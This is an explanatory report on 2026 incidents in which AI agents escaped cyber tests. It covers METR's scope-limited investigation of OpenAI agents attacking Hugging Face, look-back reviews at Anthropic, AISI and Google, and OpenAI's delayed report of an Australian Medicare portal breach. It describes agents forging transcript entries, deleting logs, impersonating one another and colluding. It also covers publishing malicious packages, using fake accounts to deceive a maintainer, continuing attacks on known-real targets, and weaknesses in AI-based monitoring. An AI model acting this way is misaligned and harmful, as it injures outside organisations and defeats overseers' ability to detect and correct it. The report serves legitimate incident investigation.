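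The argument about the gap is persuasive because these agents worked openly. They published their methods, warned one another about failures and wrote about forging in their reasoning, and METR found no agent trying to falsify that reasoning. An agent that had disguised a long series of commands would probably have mentioned it somewhere. The message board provides a partial check too. METR took 100 messages at random and could trace nearly every one to the command that wrote it, which would be surprising if agents had routinely disguised their commands. But agents had little reason to hide posting a message, so this check is weaker evidence about other commands.

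METR could not rule out large-scale forgery, because a good enough forgery leaves no signs in the transcript and only a second record can expose it. Hugging Face's own logs provide such a record for the commands that reached it, but METR had no equivalent for commands that stayed inside OpenAI's sandboxes, since it could not directly access data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

### Records within the agents' reach

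The sandboxes also contained log files that the agents could edit or delete, and they often did. Most understood that this would achieve little, and one noted that the files were "Not source of truth". Another had just exposed itself to its calculated flag, which it feared would disqualify it, and deleted files anyway because "perhaps deletion helps". Changes to the local files had no effect on the transcripts that METR later read, because OpenAI recorded those by a separate mechanism.

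An investigator with only the sandbox files would have been reading a record that its subjects had edited. The separate record avoided this problem, but it could still contain forged entries because it stored whatever results the sandbox returned.

METR found no case up to July 13 in which an agent changed an earlier entry in its real transcript. It was less sure about the following week, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems and may have gained new ways to reach stored records. OpenAI could also have altered the transcripts before handing them over. It attested that they were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. The transcripts also matched the board messages, which is some evidence that they were unaltered, though OpenAI supplied both.

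The message board was easier to tamper with. By July 19, agents had administrator permissions on the cluster that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20, so agents could probably have edited or deleted messages before then. METR saw agents try this during the period it studied, but saw none succeed. It considered a significant alteration unlikely because the agents had little to gain from one, but it had no transcripts from the days when they were most able to make one.

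Agents could also post under any name. On July 13 one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, so readers could verify that a message came from whoever had published a particular key. By the end of that day 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, out of roughly 63,000 on the board. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. For the great majority of messages, an investigator can identify the author only by finding the transcript of the agent that wrote the message.

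### Gaps in awkward places

METR had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The missing activity would matter little if the gaps were spread evenly, but the sandbox restarts that erased parts of transcripts came in waves, one late on July 9 and two larger ones between late July 10 and early July 11. The first leak of files from a Hugging Face server followed at about 04:40 on July 11. The record may therefore be less complete than average for the hours just before the break-in, when an investigator would most like to see who was planning what.

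Tampering also caused gaps. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first forged a result, probably because the agent had crashed its own machine. On the evening of July 9, the volunteers for a forgery experiment went silent, and an agent warned the others to stop the experiment. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, and that no more than four had stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. It also found weak evidence that such experiments had led to some of the restarts. If so, the agents that experimented with forgery were more likely to have incomplete transcripts.

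Some agents tried to cause restarts, hoping to wipe the part of their transcript that showed the calculated flag. METR saw no attempt succeed, but admits that a successful one could have erased the evidence that it happened. METR therefore relied on the message board, which survived restarts and contained a long history of failed attempts. The board is a reasonable substitute because agents usually reported their successes there.

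Other transcripts stop too soon. METR could tell because messages from the same agents appeared on the board later, one half an hour after the transcript's last entry and another two hours after. A third message came about three and a half hours later, but it was from a script that the agent had left running, so that agent may already have finished.

The missing endings weaken the finding that all the forgeries were small tests, because a serious forgery was most likely near the end of a run. Agents developed forgery to stage an honest-looking capture of the flag, which they would have needed most before submitting their answers. METR did not carefully investigate which methods agents used in their final submissions, and its searches found less of this activity than it expected. Many agents, however, never reached a final submission, because they stopped abruptly on July 12.

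METR first calculated that restarts had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board. It judged this too high and settled on 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change, so readers also have to take the lower figure on trust. Even if the higher figure were right, METR's general account of the attack would still hold.

### A participant as the reader

The team could not realistically have read the transcripts without AI. A transcript of a million tokens contains about 750,000 words, which would take around 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 working years, and many were several times longer than a million tokens. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Filters at first blocked some of this work, as commercial filters had blocked Hugging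 Face's, but OpenAI switched them off for the team. It also eventually raised the number of tokens the team could process from 40 million to 400 million a minute.

Sol's analysis came to well over a thousand pages. According to METR, the reports were often hard to understand and failed to highlight the most important findings. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the team asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up. GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model that sorted messages by subject, could not reliably distinguish plans to alter transcripts from plans to trick the scorer, so the team merged the two categories.

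The Indian Express reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". He explained that no single AI could read all the data, so an agent might form a false impression from its part and pass it on to the team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him as writing in August that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

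The analysis agents' most revealing mistake concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, labelling it as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that described this did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged its account substantially misleading. The team then asked another analysis agent to review the episode. It replied that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission and, as far as the attacking agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

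The second opinion repeated the first one's mistake in a stronger form. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analysis agent misses 30% of deceptive acts. If a second agent made its mistakes independently, the two together would miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second missed 80% of the acts the first had missed, because both tended to accept the same excuses, they would miss 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. Asking the same model twice is therefore much less useful than asking a different reader.

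Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the dominant problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Agents in the transcripts justified what they were doing, and Sol tended to accept their justifications. The evidence that agents forged entries and attacked Hugging Face is still fairly reliable, because Sol reported it despite this tendency and other records support much of it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is more doubtful, because a credulous analysis would tend to produce it whether or not it was true. METR gives a misdescribed code submission as representative of the most severe deception of humans that it found. OpenAI's researchers said that they had found nothing notable so far in their own monitoring for severe deception, which was still under way.

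METR also worried that its analysis agents, which chose and summarised many of the anecdotes in the report, may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The investigators read many messages and some parts of the transcripts themselves, but often could not read enough of the surrounding text to verify an anecdote.

### Could Sol have misled the investigators on purpose?

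METR says it cannot rule out that Sol lied. It did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have. The same model had taken part in the attack and had knowingly helped other agents do things outside its task. METR also worried that reading hundreds of transcripts about agents helping one another could make Sol more inclined to do the same.

Carelessness and gullibility are enough to explain the known mistakes. The chart with missing data and the invented differences between datasets protected nobody. The charitable account of the code submission did favour the attacker, but METR found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had intentionally understated the deception. A few mistakes can't show whether the agents were protecting other agents, though, because a model trying to do that would do best to make errors that looked like these.

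The team could have reduced the risk by giving some of the transcripts to a model from another company. Hugging Face had analysed its own logs with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and that could in principle have run inside OpenAI's offices. A different model might have made just as many mistakes, but it would have had less in common with the agents it was assessing. Human readers would have been a better check. METR believes that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but in six days people could check only a small sample.

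### What OpenAI allowed the team to ask

The team could not choose its own questions freely. It reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 that limited the investigation to seven:

- Which models took part, and were any of them not meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
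- How did they work together?
- Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. The other six resemble questions in a proposal that METR had published in July 2026 for investigating serious incidents with AI agents. That proposal, which The Decoder summarises, was much broader than what METR obtained.

| METR's July proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
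|---|---|
| Investigators can run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model; the team used Sol to analyse transcripts |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Training was out of scope |
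| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| Would the developer's planned fixes address the causes? | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The missing items are mostly the ones needed to explain the attack. Transcripts can show that an agent was trying to learn about the scorer, but not why training produced a model that would break into another company to do so. METR's proposal also included retraining models without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed, but the team had no means of doing anything like this.

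OpenAI also chose the dates. It told METR that the period began on June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and ended on July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The transcripts support the end date. Checking the start date was out of scope, and the team saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on July 6. For the days in between, the team had OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

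OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report included over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased others, sometimes without being sure what the original meant. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. This is a useful safeguard because it puts METR's reputation behind the claim, but readers still can't judge for themselves. METR also says that OpenAI's comments on the drafts changed the report's emphasis and tone, and readers can't see how.

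### The dispute over the scope

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the outside investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important parts. He thinks the later break-in at OpenAI probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

The evidence supports him, because METR's remaining doubts about whether agents had altered the message board or the stored transcripts mainly concern the days after July 13. OpenAI excluded those days from the outside investigation, so the investigators could not test whether the records they were using had been altered. It may have done so because its own staff were still investigating the later break-in. That could justify a delay, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the period out altogether.

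Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the limits on access. She told The Indian Express that nuclear and aircraft companies also have intellectual property to protect, but outsiders still get to examine their systems. The Uber crash investigation partly supports her argument. The NTSB needed Uber's help to interpret the company's proprietary software, but it decided for itself what to investigate and criticised Uber's management of safety.

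METR defended the arrangement without denying its limits. It argued that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, even while a company's own investigation is still changing. It credited OpenAI with supplying more data at the team's request. It was also wary of discouraging the next company, which would be free to refuse. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

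METR's defence is strongest on whether the investigation was worth doing. Without it, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how the agents organised themselves and why they attacked. METR's July proposal had also allowed for quick, narrow investigations to establish basic facts before a longer one. The August report did well as a first stage. It is a poor basis for concluding that OpenAI has dealt with the causes, and METR does not use it that way.

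METR's concern for future cooperation is harder to assess. An investigator that companies can turn away will always have a reason to be gentle, though a tougher one might get no access at all. This seems to have done limited harm, since the published findings include several that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the 700 attackers and the forged entries. But outsiders can't know what else a team with a legal right of entry would have found.

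### New agreements in November

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. The agreements cover models in training and in use inside OpenAI, not the July attack, but they address some of what the August team lacked. Apollo is to have six people working within OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training data and to versions of models saved during training. One of the claims it will test is that OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against their developers.

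The access still falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet that commitment. Mother Jones, which is more critical, reports that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo can interview, that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and that nobody has explained what Goodfire's "deep access" means. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so the magazine has an interest of its own, but the restrictions it lists come from the announcements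 by OpenAI and the assessors.

Apollo's terms on redaction are clearer than those METR described in August. As thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

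The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from an employee's careless or mistaken remark, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over what its staff can reveal. Under the same rule, Quinn Emanuel could have published the remark "we dodged a bullet" only with Cruise's attestation or independent proof.

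## Incidents found by searching old test records, 2026

The Hugging Face attack was discovered because it set off alarms at two companies. Anthropic learned of break-ins by its own models only by searching old test records, which it began doing two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. In a look-back review like this, investigators search stored transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also disclosed in 2026 that agents had acted against real targets during cyber tests.

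| | Anthropic | AISI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | January, and from April | July 25 to 28 | May |
| Who built the test | Irregular, a contractor | AISI | Irregular |
| Internet access | By mistake | Deliberate | By mistake |
| How it came to light | Searches of old transcripts | A security alert, then a review of every run | Irregular told Google in late July |
| First public account | July 30 and September 9 | August 4 | September 18 |

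### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Staff began the review on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude may have gone online. By the next day they had identified three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on July 27. By publication it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

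In all six runs, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, which shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it carried on.

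Another model, Claude Mythos 5, found instructions in the fictional environment for developers to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. At first it treated a phone number as necessary for getting the address, and it tried several ways to get money to buy one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

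In the last of the six runs, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how often Claude misbehaves when it can reach real systems. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of them it may never have gone online.

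### How a look-back review works

Investigators first have to decide which records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first review went wrong at this step. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling records for METR. It contained a fourth incident, unnoticed for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. An outsider's request for a full set of records can evidently help uncover an incident before the outsider has read any of them.

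The choice of search terms matters just as much. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to write "unauthorised" or "illegal", so a search for such words will miss it. It is better to search for traces of the act itself. For its second review, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. An agent can seldom attack an outside machine without such an address appearing in the transcript, although a script running in the background might conceal it. The drawback is that harmless transcripts also contain many web addresses.

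The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Reading them at one minute each would take one person more than 75 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Claude found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. Claude was also judging the conduct of Claude models. METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted agents' excuses too readily when reading the Hugging Face transcripts, and Claude could have the same weakness.

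Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the method. A scan that missed 40% of such incidents would still have about a 13% chance (0.6^4) of finding all four. Anthropic's staff also knew about the four in advance and could have designed the scan with them in mind. They could learn more by having someone else hide invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan caught.

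People then have to read what the screening finds and contact the apparent victims, because a simulated company looks much like a real one in a transcript. The victim can confirm that the machine exists, and the machine's logs may show what the agent reached. After seven months, however, the victim may have deleted those logs.

Human readers and victims can weed out false alarms, but nobody rechecks the transcripts that the screening passed over. The number of confirmed incidents is therefore a minimum. The share that a review finds is a product:

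share found = share in the records searched × share flagged × share recognised

Suppose, for illustration, that the records contain 90% of the incidents, the search terms flag 90% of those, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the flagged ones. The review would find about 65% of all incidents, so four confirmed cases would suggest a true total of about six.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI discovered its incident through security monitoring rather than a search of old records. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on the morning of July 28 the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation to see what else had happened. With so few runs, experts could read transcripts as well as scan them automatically.

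The evaluation compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks) using seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Reviewers listed each distinct action outside the test's scope and assessed its potential to cause real harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
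| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI describes four main kinds of behaviour: trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, deceiving real people directly, planting instructions for other AI systems to execute, and collaborating with agents in other runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the agent had noticed a machine in the simulated network regularly connecting to GitHub, a site where developers share code, and wrongly assumed that a stranger's project there was part of the target. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer objected, the agent created fake accounts to vouch for the code and edited its own earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer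 still refused the code.

The count of 19 actions depends on where the reviewers thought one action ended and the next began. The count of ten runs is more reliable, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The share of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions (9 of 43, or 21%) might have been lower if each agent had worked in isolation.

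Much of this activity was public, which gave AISI a second record of it. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. It also helped to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm and is now auditing its older evaluations for similar behaviour. METR (2026) has also done an initial scan of its own evaluations, and said at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

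### Google and the contractor's records

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, during tests run by Irregular. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Gemini guessed passwords to get into one company's network. In two other tests, it found login details exposed in public code repositories and used them. Irregular told Google in late July, after the Hugging Face attack became public. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about the breaches in September.

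Google therefore knew at least seven weeks before the public did. It said that no damage had occurred and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them. The comparison is poor because companies that offer bounties invite people to test their systems, and these three companies had not invited Gemini. OpenAI also waited for the press, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. It did not disclose its agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it.

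Irregular evidently held the records that revealed the Gemini breaches. It is unclear whether Google had its own transcripts or had searched them. A developer can review only the records it holds, and even a full transcript may not show whether an address led to a simulated machine or a real one. The contractor that set up the network is better placed to know.

A contractor can also compare incidents across its customers. One of the Gemini tests used a fictional company with a real company's name, as did the test in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. The two developers may have used the same faulty exercise, and their models might even have attacked the same company, in which case adding up the disclosures would count that company twice. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Irregular was also involved in incidents that OpenAI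 and Meta disclosed.

Irregular has an obvious interest in how people see these incidents. The developers are its customers, and Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes Gemini's internet access to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all the relevant developers in late July and had fixed every known issue. If a contractor keeps the only copy of the logs, its customers and the victims have to take statements like that on trust.

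Accounts of why Gemini stopped also differ. Google says the model stopped once it realised it had reached real companies. According to Complex, it stopped each attempt after confirming that it had access. The first would show restraint, but the second may only mean that the agent considered its task done. The transcripts could show which account is right, but Google has not even disclosed which Gemini model took part.

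### Did the agents believe they were in a simulation?

A transcript can show that an agent wrote that it was in a simulation, and when. Mythos 5 wrote this before it published its package on PyPI. It had first reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". According to Anthropic, it then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the certificate authorities for its connections, although they were genuine, and took the machines' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged, although the date was correct. When automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

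The model may have mistakenly believed that it was in a simulation. If its training data ended before 2026, the date could have looked odd, and according to the prompt, there was no internet access. But concluding that it was in a simulation also allowed it to finish its task. It could have written the same reasoning whether it believed this or was looking for a reason to continue, so the text is weak evidence for either explanation.

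The GitHub agent's efforts to cover its tracks do not show whether it believed its target was real either, because a player in a hacking exercise who expects simulated defenders also has reason to hide. AISI's initial analysis gave a "mixed picture" of what the agents believed, and according to the technical report that Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

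Investigators can learn more by rerunning an incident from its saved transcript than by only reading it. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 many times from a point in the saved GitHub transcript before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models in similar conditions. The 83% rate is much higher than the 21% in AISI's runs because every replay started from a transcript that had already led to an attack.

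Anthropic then edited the model's notes to warn it, before the attack began, that it could harm real people. According to Infobae, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had started, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic attributes this to "momentum", meaning that the model became convinced by its own progress notes that its approach was sound.

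If a false belief had been the only thing keeping the attack going, correcting it should have stopped the attack much more often. The belief therefore better explains why Mythos 5 started the attack than why it continued. The model was also inconsistent, treating the project's maintainers as simulated while describing other users in the same conversation as real. AISI's own experiments support the same conclusion. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 kept attacking after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people outside the test, and that it often acknowledged the harm when asked.

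Replays can also mislead, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. This matters less for the Mythos 5 results, since a model that suspected a test and wanted to look good would have stopped more often.

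### Faulty tests or faulty conduct?

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Anthropic had told Claude to capture a flag, said there was no internet access, and set no limits on where Claude could look. Claude used an open connection and basic techniques, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. On this view, the remedy is better test environments.

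This explains how the agents reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. Anthropic wrote that when a model recognised a real system and kept going, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. Its account of the four Opus 4.7 runs supports this for only two. In the other two, the model knew the company was real and continued, and Anthropic does not say why. Anthropic also conceded that Mythos 5 went to lengths on PyPI that fell short of ideal behaviour. By September, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic was most concerned about that model's recklessness.

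The AISI case is stronger evidence of misconduct, because the agents had internet access by design and Mythos 5 still attacked strangers. AISI's test was also flawed, since an error in the prompt led the agent in some runs to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. But Mythos 5 also went beyond the intended scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed, and it should not have needed a rule against inventing people to deceive a volunteer. Anthropic called this deception a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation.

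The other models also had internet access, but they acted outside the scope in one of 79 runs, compared with nine of 43 for Mythos 5. The set-up alone cannot explain that difference unless Mythos 5 happened to receive most of the faulty prompts.

Anthropic also suggested that more advanced models may respond more appropriately, since only its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real. It was right to add that this would need more testing, because the three models were doing different tasks and the newest one's good behaviour was seen in a single run, in which it had already broken into a company.

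### METR's collection and its investigation at Anthropic

The 44 incidents that METR had documented before these reviews began come from its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. The Decoder reports that in each one, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a sandbox or giving themselves more access than they were supposed to have. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information for the report.

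The collection shows that such behaviour was not confined to one developer. It cannot show how common the behaviour was without a count of all the runs in which nothing happened. Like a look-back review, it will also leave out incidents that companies have not noticed. When METR published it, Opus 4.6 had already broken into a real system in January and another Claude model had done so in April, but Anthropic did not find either case until the summer.

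METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents. The agreement, announced on September 9, runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. According to The Straits Times, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. OpenAI set much tighter limits on the Hugging Face investigation. On October 15, Anthropic said that it had also given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of model design.

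The eight weeks, counted from the announcement, ended on November 4. METR published a report on Anthropic the next day, but that report covers the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR does not appear to have released findings on the incidents by mid-November. Until METR does, Anthropic's account of its four break-ins, including its estimate of their number, rests mainly on the company's own reading of its records.

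## The Medicare portal breach of 2026 and the duty to report

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also reviewed its old records. In August 2026 it found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website two months earlier. The site provides statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, which runs the site, had not noticed the breach. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, and then emailed a public inbox. Australia now plans to require AI companies by law to report such incidents.

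### From the break-in to the email

According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, adds that the model was an internal experiment without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then discovered that the Medicare portal's public reporting page would pass instructions to the server without an account or password.

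Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on November 23. Information about the September 1 meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report on Guardian Australia's coverage.

| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
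| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| September 1 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles; neither raises the breach |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
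| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the usual figure of 84 days for the delay. That figure runs from the break-in on June 18, San Francisco time, to the email on September 10, Australian time. Measured in a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI took about 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to tell anyone outside the company. The one-day difference hardly matters here, but it would under a 72-hour deadline.

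OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an address that the public uses to report flaws and that staff check once a day. Staff treated the email like any other such tip, spent the next working days testing whether the flaw existed, and rated the impact "low". The portal stayed online for more than five and a half days after the email arrived.

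Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of inbox, with good reason. But his office did not hear until nine days after the email, and most of that time passed inside the government. A duty to report is of limited use unless the person who receives the report can recognise an incident and knows whom to tell.

### What Services Australia could check for itself

No one had discovered the June intrusion through the agency's logs. On September 18, staff were checking them to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported, so some logs from June still existed. Neither the agency nor the government has published what the logs showed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government also began a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate.

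As in the Hugging Face case, only OpenAI had records of the agent's task and reasoning, so Services Australia had to rely on the company for much of the story. The agency could check some details itself. For example, OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had created a small test file on the server. If the file was still there, its contents and date could confirm that part of the account.

The government's early assurances relied heavily on OpenAI's email, which said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. A briefing prepared for the minister on September 18 reported no evidence that anyone had accessed "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". The briefing's list matches OpenAI's except that it adds "data", although OpenAI had told the agency that the model read internal files. Anyone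 who saw only the briefing could have taken this for the agency's own finding.

Ten days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The statement, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime or may have changed what it counted as a credential. The email had disclosed that the model read program settings, where developers often store passwords. OpenAI still maintained that the model had seen no individual patient's records. That is easier to believe because Australian officials said the portal held only aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle claims.

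In September Marles described the agents' contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal", which was premature. According to OpenAI's statement, agents found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to query a reporting system. A crime statistics office in New South Wales returned configuration data and operational logs to a model using its public map. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible, so these contacts were not all break-ins.

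### What parliament and the government's review added

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned it was better to tell people early with partial information. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

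A committee member asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. According to Antena 3, Guardian Australia then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the final text. Since Kwon had said he was unsure, his answer is poor evidence of an attempt to mislead, but it shows why a committee should ask for documents as well as testimony.

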